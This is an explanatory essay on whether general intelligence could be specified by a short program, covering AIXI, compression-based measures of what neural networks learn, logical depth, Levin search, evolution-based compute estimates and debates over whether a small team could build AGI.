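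With these numbers, a program for the normal computer needs only about seven extra bits to run on the distorted one. Running the distorted computer's programs on the normal one requires an interpreter that contains a description of π. If π is a policy that guesses every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will also be right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

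Leike and Hutter draw further conclusions:

- AIXI can score close to the lowest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence if the measure uses a different computer from AIXI.
- Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can come close to the highest score on a suitable computer.
- AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But so is every other policy, because for each one there are environments that reward exactly what it does.

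In his thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike also describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action at all.

The objection that nobody would choose such a computer is hard to make precise, because no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, and an ordinary programming language has no built-in threats of hell. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily computers can simulate one another, but found that his method had no solution. We could require that a computer be easy to simulate on some reference computer, but then someone has to choose the reference.

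The second premise of the argument from AIXI is therefore true only relative to a choice of U, which AIXI's one-line definition does not specify. The missing specification could be as short as "use an ordinary programming language", but no theorem shows that this would be enough.

The underlying problem is that AIXI learns only about the actions it takes. More exploration helps, and a rule for it can be short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But exploration can be fatal in a world with cliffs and poisons. Leike and Hutter note that one agent with a proven guarantee has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

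Animals avoid much of this danger because they are born with useful fears and reflexes. In 2012 Hutter acknowledged that a robot with AIXI for a brain would start with essentially no knowledge of our world and would need a teacher, or it would run out of battery. He left open whether self-preservation can be learned or has to be partly innate. If it does have to be partly innate, a practical agent needs some counterpart to Byrnes's steering subsystem, which AIXI's equation doesn't include.

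### No free lunch

Another objection applies to every general learner. In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem for learning. It shows that if every possible relationship between inputs and outputs is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well, on average, on cases they haven't seen. Wolpert and William Macready published similar theorems for optimization in 1997.

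The 256 possible sequences of eight bits illustrate why. If all are equally likely, then after any seven bits the eighth is as likely to be 0 as 1. Someone who has seen 0101010 will be right half the time whether they predict 0 or 1. A learner can do better than chance on some sequences only by doing worse on others. This argument assumes that all sequences are equally likely, so by itself it doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible, or that a successful learner has to contain a lot of specific knowledge about its world.

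The usual reply is that real data is far more regular than the theorem assumes. A good compressor can shrink English text to a fraction of its size, for example. The theorem treats all sequences as equally likely, and nearly all of them are as patternless as coin tosses. Solomonoff's prior gives regular sequences more weight, so that assumption doesn't hold for it.

In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this argument for neural networks. They found that networks designed for images could compress unrelated kinds of data, and that even language models with random connection strengths favor simple sequences. A bias towards simplicity is therefore useful in many fields, and engineers don't need a separate bias for each.

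Legg and Hutter justified their weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but objects to this justification. The objection has some force, because no logical rule guarantees that future data will be compressible, even if past data was. But humans depend on the same assumption, since they could not learn in a world without regularities either. For the question of description length, it is enough that our world is regular.

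The no free lunch theorems show that a learner needs some bias, but not that the bias has to be long, and "prefer short programs" is about as short as a bias can be. A practical learner probably needs more than that, because it also has to find regularities in the time available. Encrypted text has a short description, the original text plus the key, but a preference for short programs won't help anyone find it. Useful biases favor patterns that are common and easy to find, such as the tendency of nearby points in an image to be similar. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify enough of these biases for a practical learner.

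### The theory since 2024

AIXI is still the standard theory of an ideal agent. Google DeepMind's summary of *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". The book is a gentle introduction but runs to 500 pages, so AIXI's one-line definition is short partly because it relies on so much other mathematics.

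Researchers have extended the theory to some cases that the original left out. AIXI maximizes an external reward, while *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes it to agents with other goals. The paper also notes that it is hard to prove such universal agents optimal. AIXI considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself isn't computable, it can't represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. According to Genewein and colleagues, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues deals with this by letting an agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

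Both extensions change the definition without making it practical. Genewein and colleagues say that modern AI has not mainly come from this theory, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a modern engine. They also object to the Legg-Hutter measure because average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for a system that has to be useful in ours.

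Genewein and colleagues see a connection between AIXI and large language models. Training adjusts a language model to give higher probability to the text that actually comes next, which also makes it a better compressor. A large enough network, trained on data from enough different programs, could in principle approach Solomonoff's predictor. They cite work from 2023 and 2026 showing that this predictor can in principle also do most of AIXI's planning. They take this as some support for the idea that training a huge predictor and then adding planning could get much of the way to general intelligence, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. They also note that current models still have trouble with continuous learning, very long inputs and robust planning.

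If that connection holds, AIXI supports the claim that a simple principle, predicting well and planning with the predictions, can underlie general intelligence. The principle still needs a good prior, which the equation doesn't supply because it leaves the choice of U open. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on as much data as possible from interesting sources may solve this. The agent's information about what kind of world to expect would then come from the data rather than the program.

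## Where the bits of a trained neural network come from

Unlike AIXI, language models can be run, and anyone with the right files can measure what goes into them. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its connection strengths, or weights, start out random, and training adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program, the data, the computation and the trained network all have definite sizes, which differ enormously.

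### Counting two small models

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spent years writing programs that train a language model in as few lines as he can. His 2015 version took about 112 lines and a numerical library, according to *Microgpt.dev*. In February 2026 he released a version in 200 lines of plain Python with no outside libraries. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that it contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". The program learns to invent names. It has 4,192 weights and trains for 1,000 steps, on one name per step, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026).

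Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, is a more useful example. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code train a small chatbot from scratch. They also cover splitting text into tokens, the later training on conversations and a web page for chatting. The standard version can hold a simple conversation but makes many mistakes.

| | microgpt | nanochat |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 200 lines | about 8,000 lines |
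| Weights | 4,192 (34 kilobytes) | 561 million (1.1 gigabytes) |
| Main training data | 1,000 names (7 kilobytes) | 11.2 billion tokens (about 54 gigabytes) |
| Operations | about 2 × 10⁸ | about 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row uses a standard rule that training N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations.

At 320 bits a line, nanochat's code comes to about 2.6 million bits, half a percent of the 500 million bits in functional DNA. The code depends on PyTorch, a far longer library, but microgpt trains the same general kind of network without it. So PyTorch mostly adds speed and convenience, not a hidden learning algorithm.

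Commercial systems add much more code to spread the work over many thousands of chips, recover when some fail, and filter the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that much research on models has served to make larger training runs possible, for example by keeping the calculations stable. Companies also train their models on large collections of tasks with automatically checked answers. It's debatable whether those tasks count as program or data, because people design them to teach particular skills. The leading companies keep their code secret, so outsiders can't say how long it is.

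### Why the weights need no description of their own

The weights of nanochat take up about 9 billion bits, 3,500 times as many as its code. But the code, the training data and the random seed together determine the weights, so someone who has the data needs only the code and the seed to reproduce them. The seed is a number, only a few bits long, from which the computer generates all its "random" choices, including the starting weights. In microgpt the seed is 42, and *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains that every run therefore makes the same choices in the same order. Large networks are harder to reproduce exactly because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, but engineers can use software that avoids this.

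For microgpt, this description is shorter than a list of the weights, even if we count the data. The code takes about 64,000 bits and the thousand names about 57,000, for a total of 121,000, while the weights take 268,000.

Nanochat's training data is about fifty times as long as its weights, so most of the data can't have ended up in them. The code has only 2.6 million bits, so almost all the information in the weights beyond that amount came from the data, but we can't tell from this how much there was. File size is a poor measure, because a network with a billion weights would fill a large file even if it had trained on a single sentence.

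### Measuring what a model has learned

Data compression provides a better measure. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token to which it assigns probability p takes only log₂(1/p) bits to send. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to compress a megabyte of news articles published after the model's release. The model needed 0.80 bits per byte, while gzip, an ordinary compressor, needed 3.03.

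But the receiver also needs the model, whose weights take up 600 megabytes. When Greene included them, the total rose to 4,801 bits per byte. The text would have to be about 2.9 gigabytes long before the model did better than zstd, a newer compressor than gzip.

Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same code and the same random seed, so they have identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's current probabilities. The receiver decodes it, and both then train their networks on it, so the networks stay identical. They repeat this for every token. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and a trained network. The total number of bits sent is the length of the code plus the sum of the losses, where each token's loss is the number of bits used to encode it.

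This total covers both the text and the network. To separate them, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, subtract the bits that the finished network would need for the same text:

information learned ≈ Σ [log₂(1/pₜ) − log₂(1/qₜ)]

Here pₜ is the probability that the network gave to token t when the token first appeared in training, and qₜ is the probability that the finished network gives it. This quantity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and very small for a simple pattern, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. It is large only if the network keeps improving for a long time.

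Microgpt predicts one of 27 symbols at a time. Each symbol takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits at the start of training and about 3.4 bits by the end. If the loss fell in a straight line over the roughly 7,100 symbols in a thousand names, the area between the loss curve and its final value would be about 4,800 bits. Loss usually falls fastest at the start, so the true figure is probably lower. The program has therefore learned less than a fiftieth of what its weights could store.

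A rough estimate for nanochat is possible with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the amount of training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that limited data adds about B/D^β to a language model's loss, where D is the number of tokens, B is about 411 and β is about 0.28. The area is then

β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1 − β)

For 11.2 billion tokens, this comes to about 4 billion bits after conversion from the formula's natural logarithms. That is half a gigabyte, or 1,500 times the length of the code.

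Finzi and colleagues warn that the subtraction isn't rigorous, and they also use a stricter method. A student network learns from text that a teacher network generates, and the sender transmits only what the student needs to reproduce that text. This method typically gives figures several times lower, but even a fifth of 4 billion bits would be 300 times the length of nanochat's code. The bits of a trained language model therefore come overwhelmingly from text, nearly all of which people wrote.

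### Epiplexity and learning without data

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its code and the rules of chess are short, and together with a random seed they determine its weights. The weights therefore hold very little information by Kolmogorov's measure, although they take up megabytes and the program plays better with them than any human.

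Finzi and colleagues think this shows that the measure is wrong for learners with limited computation. They propose another, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within T steps, and find the program P that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner can find in it in T steps. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random to that learner. The output of a good cipher is nearly all time-bounded entropy and has almost no epiplexity.

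They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbors. There are only 256 such rules, so naming one takes eight bits. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row after 48 steps from the starting row:

- Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern. The models learned it almost at once, so the epiplexity was low.
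- Rule 30 produces apparent noise. The models made no progress, so the epiplexity was again low.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. The models improved slowly for as long as training continued, and the epiplexity was high.

Another experiment with rule 54 showed how a model can use more computation in place of a longer description. Models that had to predict the final row directly learned more structure as they got more computation, presumably because they were learning how different patterns move and collide. Models that could work through the steps in between did worse with little computation, but above a certain amount they suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably found the short solution, which is to apply the rule 48 times.

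A fast program may therefore have to be much longer than a slow one that does the same job. AlphaZero's weights take many bits to store because they let a computer choose a good move quickly, without repeating thousands of hours of self-play. Similarly, the shortest description of a mind could be a small learning program that runs for years, while any description that works immediately has to include what the program learned.

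Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a simulator's output can teach a learner a great deal, but that the output's epiplexity can fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues stress that estimates of epiplexity do not guarantee useful learning, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to its later task.

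Measured epiplexity was higher in text than in chess games or images. In one collection of small images, over 99% of the information was random detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. The higher epiplexity of text may help explain why models trained on it acquire such broad abilities. Writers have already left out most of the random detail and kept what other people might want to know.

### The case that a short program is enough

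Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the core of modern AI is simple. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that its many techniques mostly use the intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a very large amount of data.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's figures for average loss on a fixed set of test data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that reached 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. AI has also found flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the skills needed for AI research.

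The most important improvements to the learning program also seem to have been short. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarizes experiments in which two changes accounted for 91% of the efficiency gains when the results were extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network, to the transformer, which takes at most a few hundred lines of code. The other was a better balance between network size and the amount of data, which can be specified with little more than a ratio. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

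Better algorithms have also reduced the need for computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of training losses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which he credits to rapid algorithmic progress. Those models still used up to 2.5 million times as many operations as nanochat. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credits better algorithms for many recent gains but says computation remains an important foundation.

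The term "algorithmic progress" can be misleading, however. Epoch AI notes that estimates of it usually include better data, which may account for most of the gain. Patel and Han tested this by combining training methods and collections of text from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were small, and they suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large ones. Still, if much of the progress comes from choosing better text, less of it is due to the learning program.

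### Whether language models borrow their intelligence

People who doubt that language models reveal a simple core of intelligence can cite the same bit counts. Nearly all the bits come from text that records human thinking, including proofs, arguments, plans and corrected mistakes, so a model can pick up ways of reasoning that people took thousands of years to invent. On this view, the training program is short because the hard part is in the data, and the learning algorithm that let humans invent those ways of reasoning is still missing. Byrnes, for example, expects that algorithm to come from a different kind of AI, closer to the brain.

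Children learn from far fewer words than language models do, which supports this objection. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Even nanochat trains on about 80 times as many, and large models train on trillions. Children also get far more raw data from seeing, touching and moving than from words alone. Visual data can't explain the difference, though, because people born blind also learn to talk and reason. Human learning probably has some advantage that current training programs lack, whether it comes from a better algorithm or from information in the genome.

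A model that borrows from people can still learn more than they know. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, but a model predicting the name the detective is about to reveal has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues also tested this with sequences of eight symbols, generated from a table of probabilities. When they hid part of the table, models learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence itself, although the program that generated the sequences never did any estimating.

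Models learn from more than human text. After pretraining, the initial training on text, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length. As Turing observed, a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit. Large gains in ability can therefore come from very little new information if the model has already learned a great deal from text.

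The new mathematical results make it hard to maintain that these systems only repeat what they were given. Human mathematicians also borrow from earlier work. The objection that these systems depend on human culture is stronger when they are compared with humanity as a whole, which developed mathematics and science without a library from an earlier civilization. AlphaZero learned board games without human examples, but the rules of a board game provide a perfect simulation to practice in. No one has yet built a system that becomes broadly competent without learning from human culture.

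Whether a language model has a short description therefore depends on whether the description must include what the model learned from human writing. If not, a program of some thousands of lines may be enough for a very capable learner, as Carmack and Chollet suggested, though the code of the best systems is secret and surely longer than nanochat's. If so, even nanochat would need hundreds of millions of bits or more, at least as many as all the functional DNA in the human genome. But the people who wrote the text started with only that DNA and an ordinary environment, so a learner can in principle do without human writing if it has as many lifetimes as they did.

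## Why a short program need not be cheap, quick to find or within a small team's reach

If general intelligence has a short description, it may seem to follow that an AGI will be cheap to run and that a few people will soon write one, perhaps without warning. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The program is short, so it will run cheaply.
2. The program is short, so someone will find it quickly.
3. A program that short is within reach of a few people.
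4. A few people can work unnoticed, so AGI will arrive suddenly.

None of these conclusions follows from the program's length alone. Each also needs a premise about running time, how a search works, what a team needs besides an idea, or how abilities grow.

### Logical depth

A short program can still take a long time to run, as AIXItl would. The length of a description does not measure this computation. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett proposes a measure that does, called logical depth, which is the plausible number of steps in the computation that produced an object.

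The definition uses a computer that runs random programs, as in Solomonoff's prior. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints x and stops, and let Pₜ(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. The object x is t steps deep, with b bits of confidence, if

Pₜ(x)/P(x) < 2^(−b)

For example, suppose that only two programs print x. One has 1,000 bits and takes 10²⁰ steps, and the other has 1,030 bits and takes a million. Coin tosses produce the slow program about a billion (2³⁰) times as often as the fast one. For any t below 10²⁰, the ratio is therefore less than 2^(−30), so x is almost 10²⁰ steps deep with 30 bits of confidence. Someone who finds x can be nearly certain that a long computation produced it.

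A record of coin tosses is shallow, because copying it out is fast and no other program for printing it is much shorter. A million zeros are shallow too, since a short loop prints them quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep. A short program can print them slowly, and Bennett mentions no short program that prints them fast, but nobody has proved that none exists. An old object can also be shallow. A rock may have existed for billions of years, but it is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history.

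Bennett's "slow growth law" holds that no quick process can turn a shallow object into a deep one. An adult mind may well be deep, though nobody can prove it. If so, a short learning program can produce one only through a long computation or from data that is already deep. Bennett observes that deep objects tend to make their surroundings deep, and human writing is a likely example, since it comes from brains that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. A language model trained on that writing can probably skip much of the computation that produced it.

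The brain is the best evidence that general intelligence doesn't need an absurd amount of computation. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain, given the right software. Thirty years last about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up and learning a profession would take about 10²⁴ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶, so AI companies can easily afford the brain's total. But these figures are for a program that may be as long as the genome allows. A 10,000-line program might work differently and be far slower.

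A theorem in Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) limits how long a short program can take, but the limit can be too large to be useful. The program takes an exact specification of a problem and searches through all possible proofs for faster programs that provably solve it, while running the fastest one it has found. It is only slightly longer than the specification, and it takes at most about five times as long as any provably correct program, plus a constant. The constant covers the search for a proof, and if the proof has 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula allows more than 10³⁰² steps. Hutter adds that for poorly specified problems the theorem "does not help at all", and nobody has an exact specification of general intelligence.

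### Levin search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a general method for finding programs. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces it with two programs that might each solve a problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both side by side, and will wait at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone. Levin search does this with all programs at once. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computer's time, and the search checks every output, since most programs print something useless or never stop. If a program of l bits solves the problem, Levin search succeeds within

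2^l × (time to run the program + time to check its answer)

If a 20-bit program takes 1,000 steps to run and check, the search finds it within about a billion steps, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer. A program of 1,000 bits, or about three lines of code, is one of 2^1000 programs of that length, which is about 10³⁰¹. Kurzweil estimates that the design of the brain takes 25 megabytes, and there are 2^200,000,000 programs of that length, a number with 60 million digits.

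Running time matters much less than length in such a search. Levin also defined a measure of complexity that adds a program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. By this measure, the 10²⁴ operations of a human upbringing add only about 80 bits.

Many of the other candidate programs might also work. If one program in 2¹⁰⁰ were an AGI, a search would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, no matter how long the programs were. But Levin search is practical only when checking is fast, and a candidate for general intelligence needs time to learn before it can be judged. If each test took 10²⁴ operations, including the time to learn, 10²⁷ operations would allow only a thousand tests. A blind search of that size would probably succeed only if at least one candidate in a thousand worked.

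The second step of the reasoning therefore requires a search in which partial solutions lead to better ones. Hutter writes that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the first practical versions of Levin search by choosing the programming language carefully, setting problems of increasing difficulty and reusing parts of earlier solutions. Natural selection and the training of neural networks also build on partial success. Whether a short AGI program is quick to find depends on whether unfinished versions of it do something useful.

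### One-way functions and the search for short programs

A clever method might find short programs without trying every candidate. Whether a general method of this kind exists depends on whether secure encryption is possible.

Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within a set time, such as n² steps for a string of n bits. The time limit makes Kᵗ computable, because a computer can run every candidate program up to the limit, but this takes an exponential number of steps. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a well-known candidate. Private-key encryption and digital signatures can be secure only if one-way functions exist.

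Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard on average", meaning that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong for at least a small share of long strings, such as one in n² strings of length n. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets this to mean that efficient procedures can't reliably recover the length of a string's shortest description from the string alone. Liu and Pass note that the equivalence also holds for finding the shortest program itself.

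One half of the proof starts with a function that takes a program and its length, runs the program for the allowed time, and returns the length and whatever the program printed. This function is easy to compute. Reversing it for a string x means finding a program of a given length that prints x. Anyone who could do that could find the shortest program by trying each length in turn, starting with the smallest. So if finding shortest programs is hard, the function must be hard to reverse.

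The other half uses one-way functions to expand a short random seed, much like a cipher's key, into a longer string that looks random but has a short description. An algorithm that could measure description length would tell such strings from truly random ones, which would break the encryption. Liu and Pass need a special kind of generator for these strings because they are rare, and an algorithm that is right about most strings could still be wrong about them.

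The theorem also bears on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If so, one-way functions do not exist, and there is an efficient way to find the shortest fast program that prints a given string. The question was still open when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on December 3, 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, but points out that P could equal NP with an algorithm "too slow to ever use". A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average.

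If secure encryption is possible, people may be unable to find the short, fast program that produced some data. But Liu and Pass's result doesn't estimate how hard it is to find a program for general intelligence, because it concerns random strings, and real-world data is far more regular. Engineers also need only a program that works, not the shortest one.

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network of three units is NP-complete, so no method can always do it efficiently unless P = NP. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights. They don't look for the smallest network that fits the data, and larger ones are usually much easier to train. A long AGI program may likewise be easier to find than the shortest one.

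### What the search cost evolution

The computer scientist Eric Baum thinks the mind is a compact program that took evolution a vast amount of computation to find. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), he argues that so little code can handle so many problems only because it exploits the structure of the world. For example, it considers just the few possibilities that make sense. Children learn quickly because the genes evolution found have already narrowed down the possibilities. If Baum is right, the program's small size is a reason to expect a difficult search, because it is hard to compress so much competence into so few bits.

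Baum's argument explains why a child needs less experience than a program that starts from nothing. It doesn't show that engineers must search as much as evolution did. For most animals, survival didn't test anything like general intelligence, and natural selection loses most helpful mutations by chance.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation involved in a draft report on when AI would transform the economy. Her "evolution anchor" is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that each one's nervous system performed about 10⁴ operations per second. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations.

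Cotra's "genome anchor" is the amount of computation needed to train a system with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. The system gets feedback very slowly, much as feedback on a genome comes through natural selection only once a generation. Her central estimate was about 10³³ operations. She gave each of the two anchors a weight of 10% in her forecast and relied mostly on estimates for training ordinary neural networks.

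Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that evolution's computation has no fixed relation to what engineers need, because engineers search completely differently. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had expected better algorithms to halve the necessary computation every two to three years. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for language models had been halving about every eight months.

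At that rate, the genome anchor would halve nine times from 2020 to 2026, to about 2 × 10³⁰ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a ten-thousandth of that. They don't refute Cotra's estimate, because they may not be transformative in her sense. But they show that engineers can build very capable learners without repeating evolution's search, at least when the learners can train on human writing. The figure of 10⁴¹ isn't a firm upper limit either, since evolution on Earth may have been lucky.

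### An algorithm that nobody found for 27 years

A recent result in computer science shows how long people can overlook a fairly simple algorithm. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

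In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that needs, apart from minor factors, only 2^(C × n log log n/√log n) steps, where C is a constant. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by October 28, in the same week. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. A month later, Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written a self-contained 18-page proof.

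For 27 years, specialists had missed an algorithm that fits into 18 pages, proof included. Many relied on the hypothesis in their own work, so probably few were trying to refute it. Researchers could likewise overlook a simple learning algorithm if most of them thought that kind of approach was hopeless. Simplifying the result was much faster than finding it, partly because anyone can check a proof. A new theory of intelligence would be harder to check.

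The algorithm also illustrates how a short program can still require a lot of computation. For a million variables, log log n/√log n is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, so unless C is small, the algorithm saves little or nothing at that size. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities.

### Learning rules found by machine

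Computers can also search for learning algorithms. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that automated methods may lead the design of such algorithms in the future. Its system, DiscoRL, looks for a reinforcement learning rule, which people normally write. The rule determines how an agent's network changes in response to actions and rewards. A second network, the teacher, produces the targets that the agent's network moves towards. DiscoRL trains agents on many games and adjusts the teacher so that the agents earn more reward.

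*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that a rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat earlier hand-designed rules on those games. It also worked on games outside the set, such as the dungeon game *NetHack*. A rule discovered on 103 games did even better.

The larger run reported in *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours, which is about 123,000 core-hours, or 14 years on a single core. At roughly a dollar per core-hour, a price Google has charged for such chips, the run would cost about $120,000, excluding salaries and failed attempts. A start-up could afford one such run, but other searches cost much more. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that experiments of this kind can take thousands of TPU-months.

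Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried the same approach with a small amount of compute, about 616 GPU-hours. The sixteen training games came from random neural networks instead of human designers. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 evaluation games, but on most of them it lost to DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015. Those losses included all six games designed by people. Gaspard can't tell whether the rule lost because the training games were too similar or because the training was too short.

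People guided these searches by choosing the games and designing most of the agent, and the teacher improved through many small adjustments rather than blind guesses. The discovered rule isn't obviously short either, because it consists of the weights of a network, while the core of DQN's rule fits on one line. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues did use a computer search to find a short rule, a few-line optimizer called Lion, but the search started from a good optimizer that people had designed. In both cases the computer improved one part of a learning system whose other parts people already had, which is much easier than finding a general learner from scratch.

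### The brain in a box in a basement

In a 2025 essay subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", Byrnes makes the most detailed recent case that a small team could build AGI. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which human brains use and large language models don't. His main evidence is that people with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors invented science and built a world economy, without anyone training them for it. He thinks a few researchers might discover the algorithm while most of the field works on something else. He guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years to produce a machine that outthinks people in essentially every field.

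Byrnes had argued earlier, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, that engineers don't need to know how neurons carry out the algorithm. His example is a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls a rhythm in the stomach of crustaceans. Decades of research haven't fully explained how it works, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of Python. He expects that people can understand the purpose of anything useful the neocortex does and write ordinary code that achieves it. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, with no simple explanation.

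The example supports Byrnes's claim that a messy mechanism can have a simple function. But a rhythm is easy to program because everyone knows what a rhythm is. No one can yet say as precisely what the neocortex computes, and finding that out may be most of the work. Byrnes admits that his expectation of AGI within a few decades was a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

Hanson has opposed this view since his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, because he expects most of a mind's power to come from accumulated content. A small team can't produce all that content by itself, just as a company can't make everything it uses. Hanson therefore expects many organizations to improve AI at similar rates and to share or copy one another's advances. For one team to leap ahead of the rest of the world, a single insight would have to matter more than nearly everything else combined, and he thinks such insights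 have been very rare in the history of technology.

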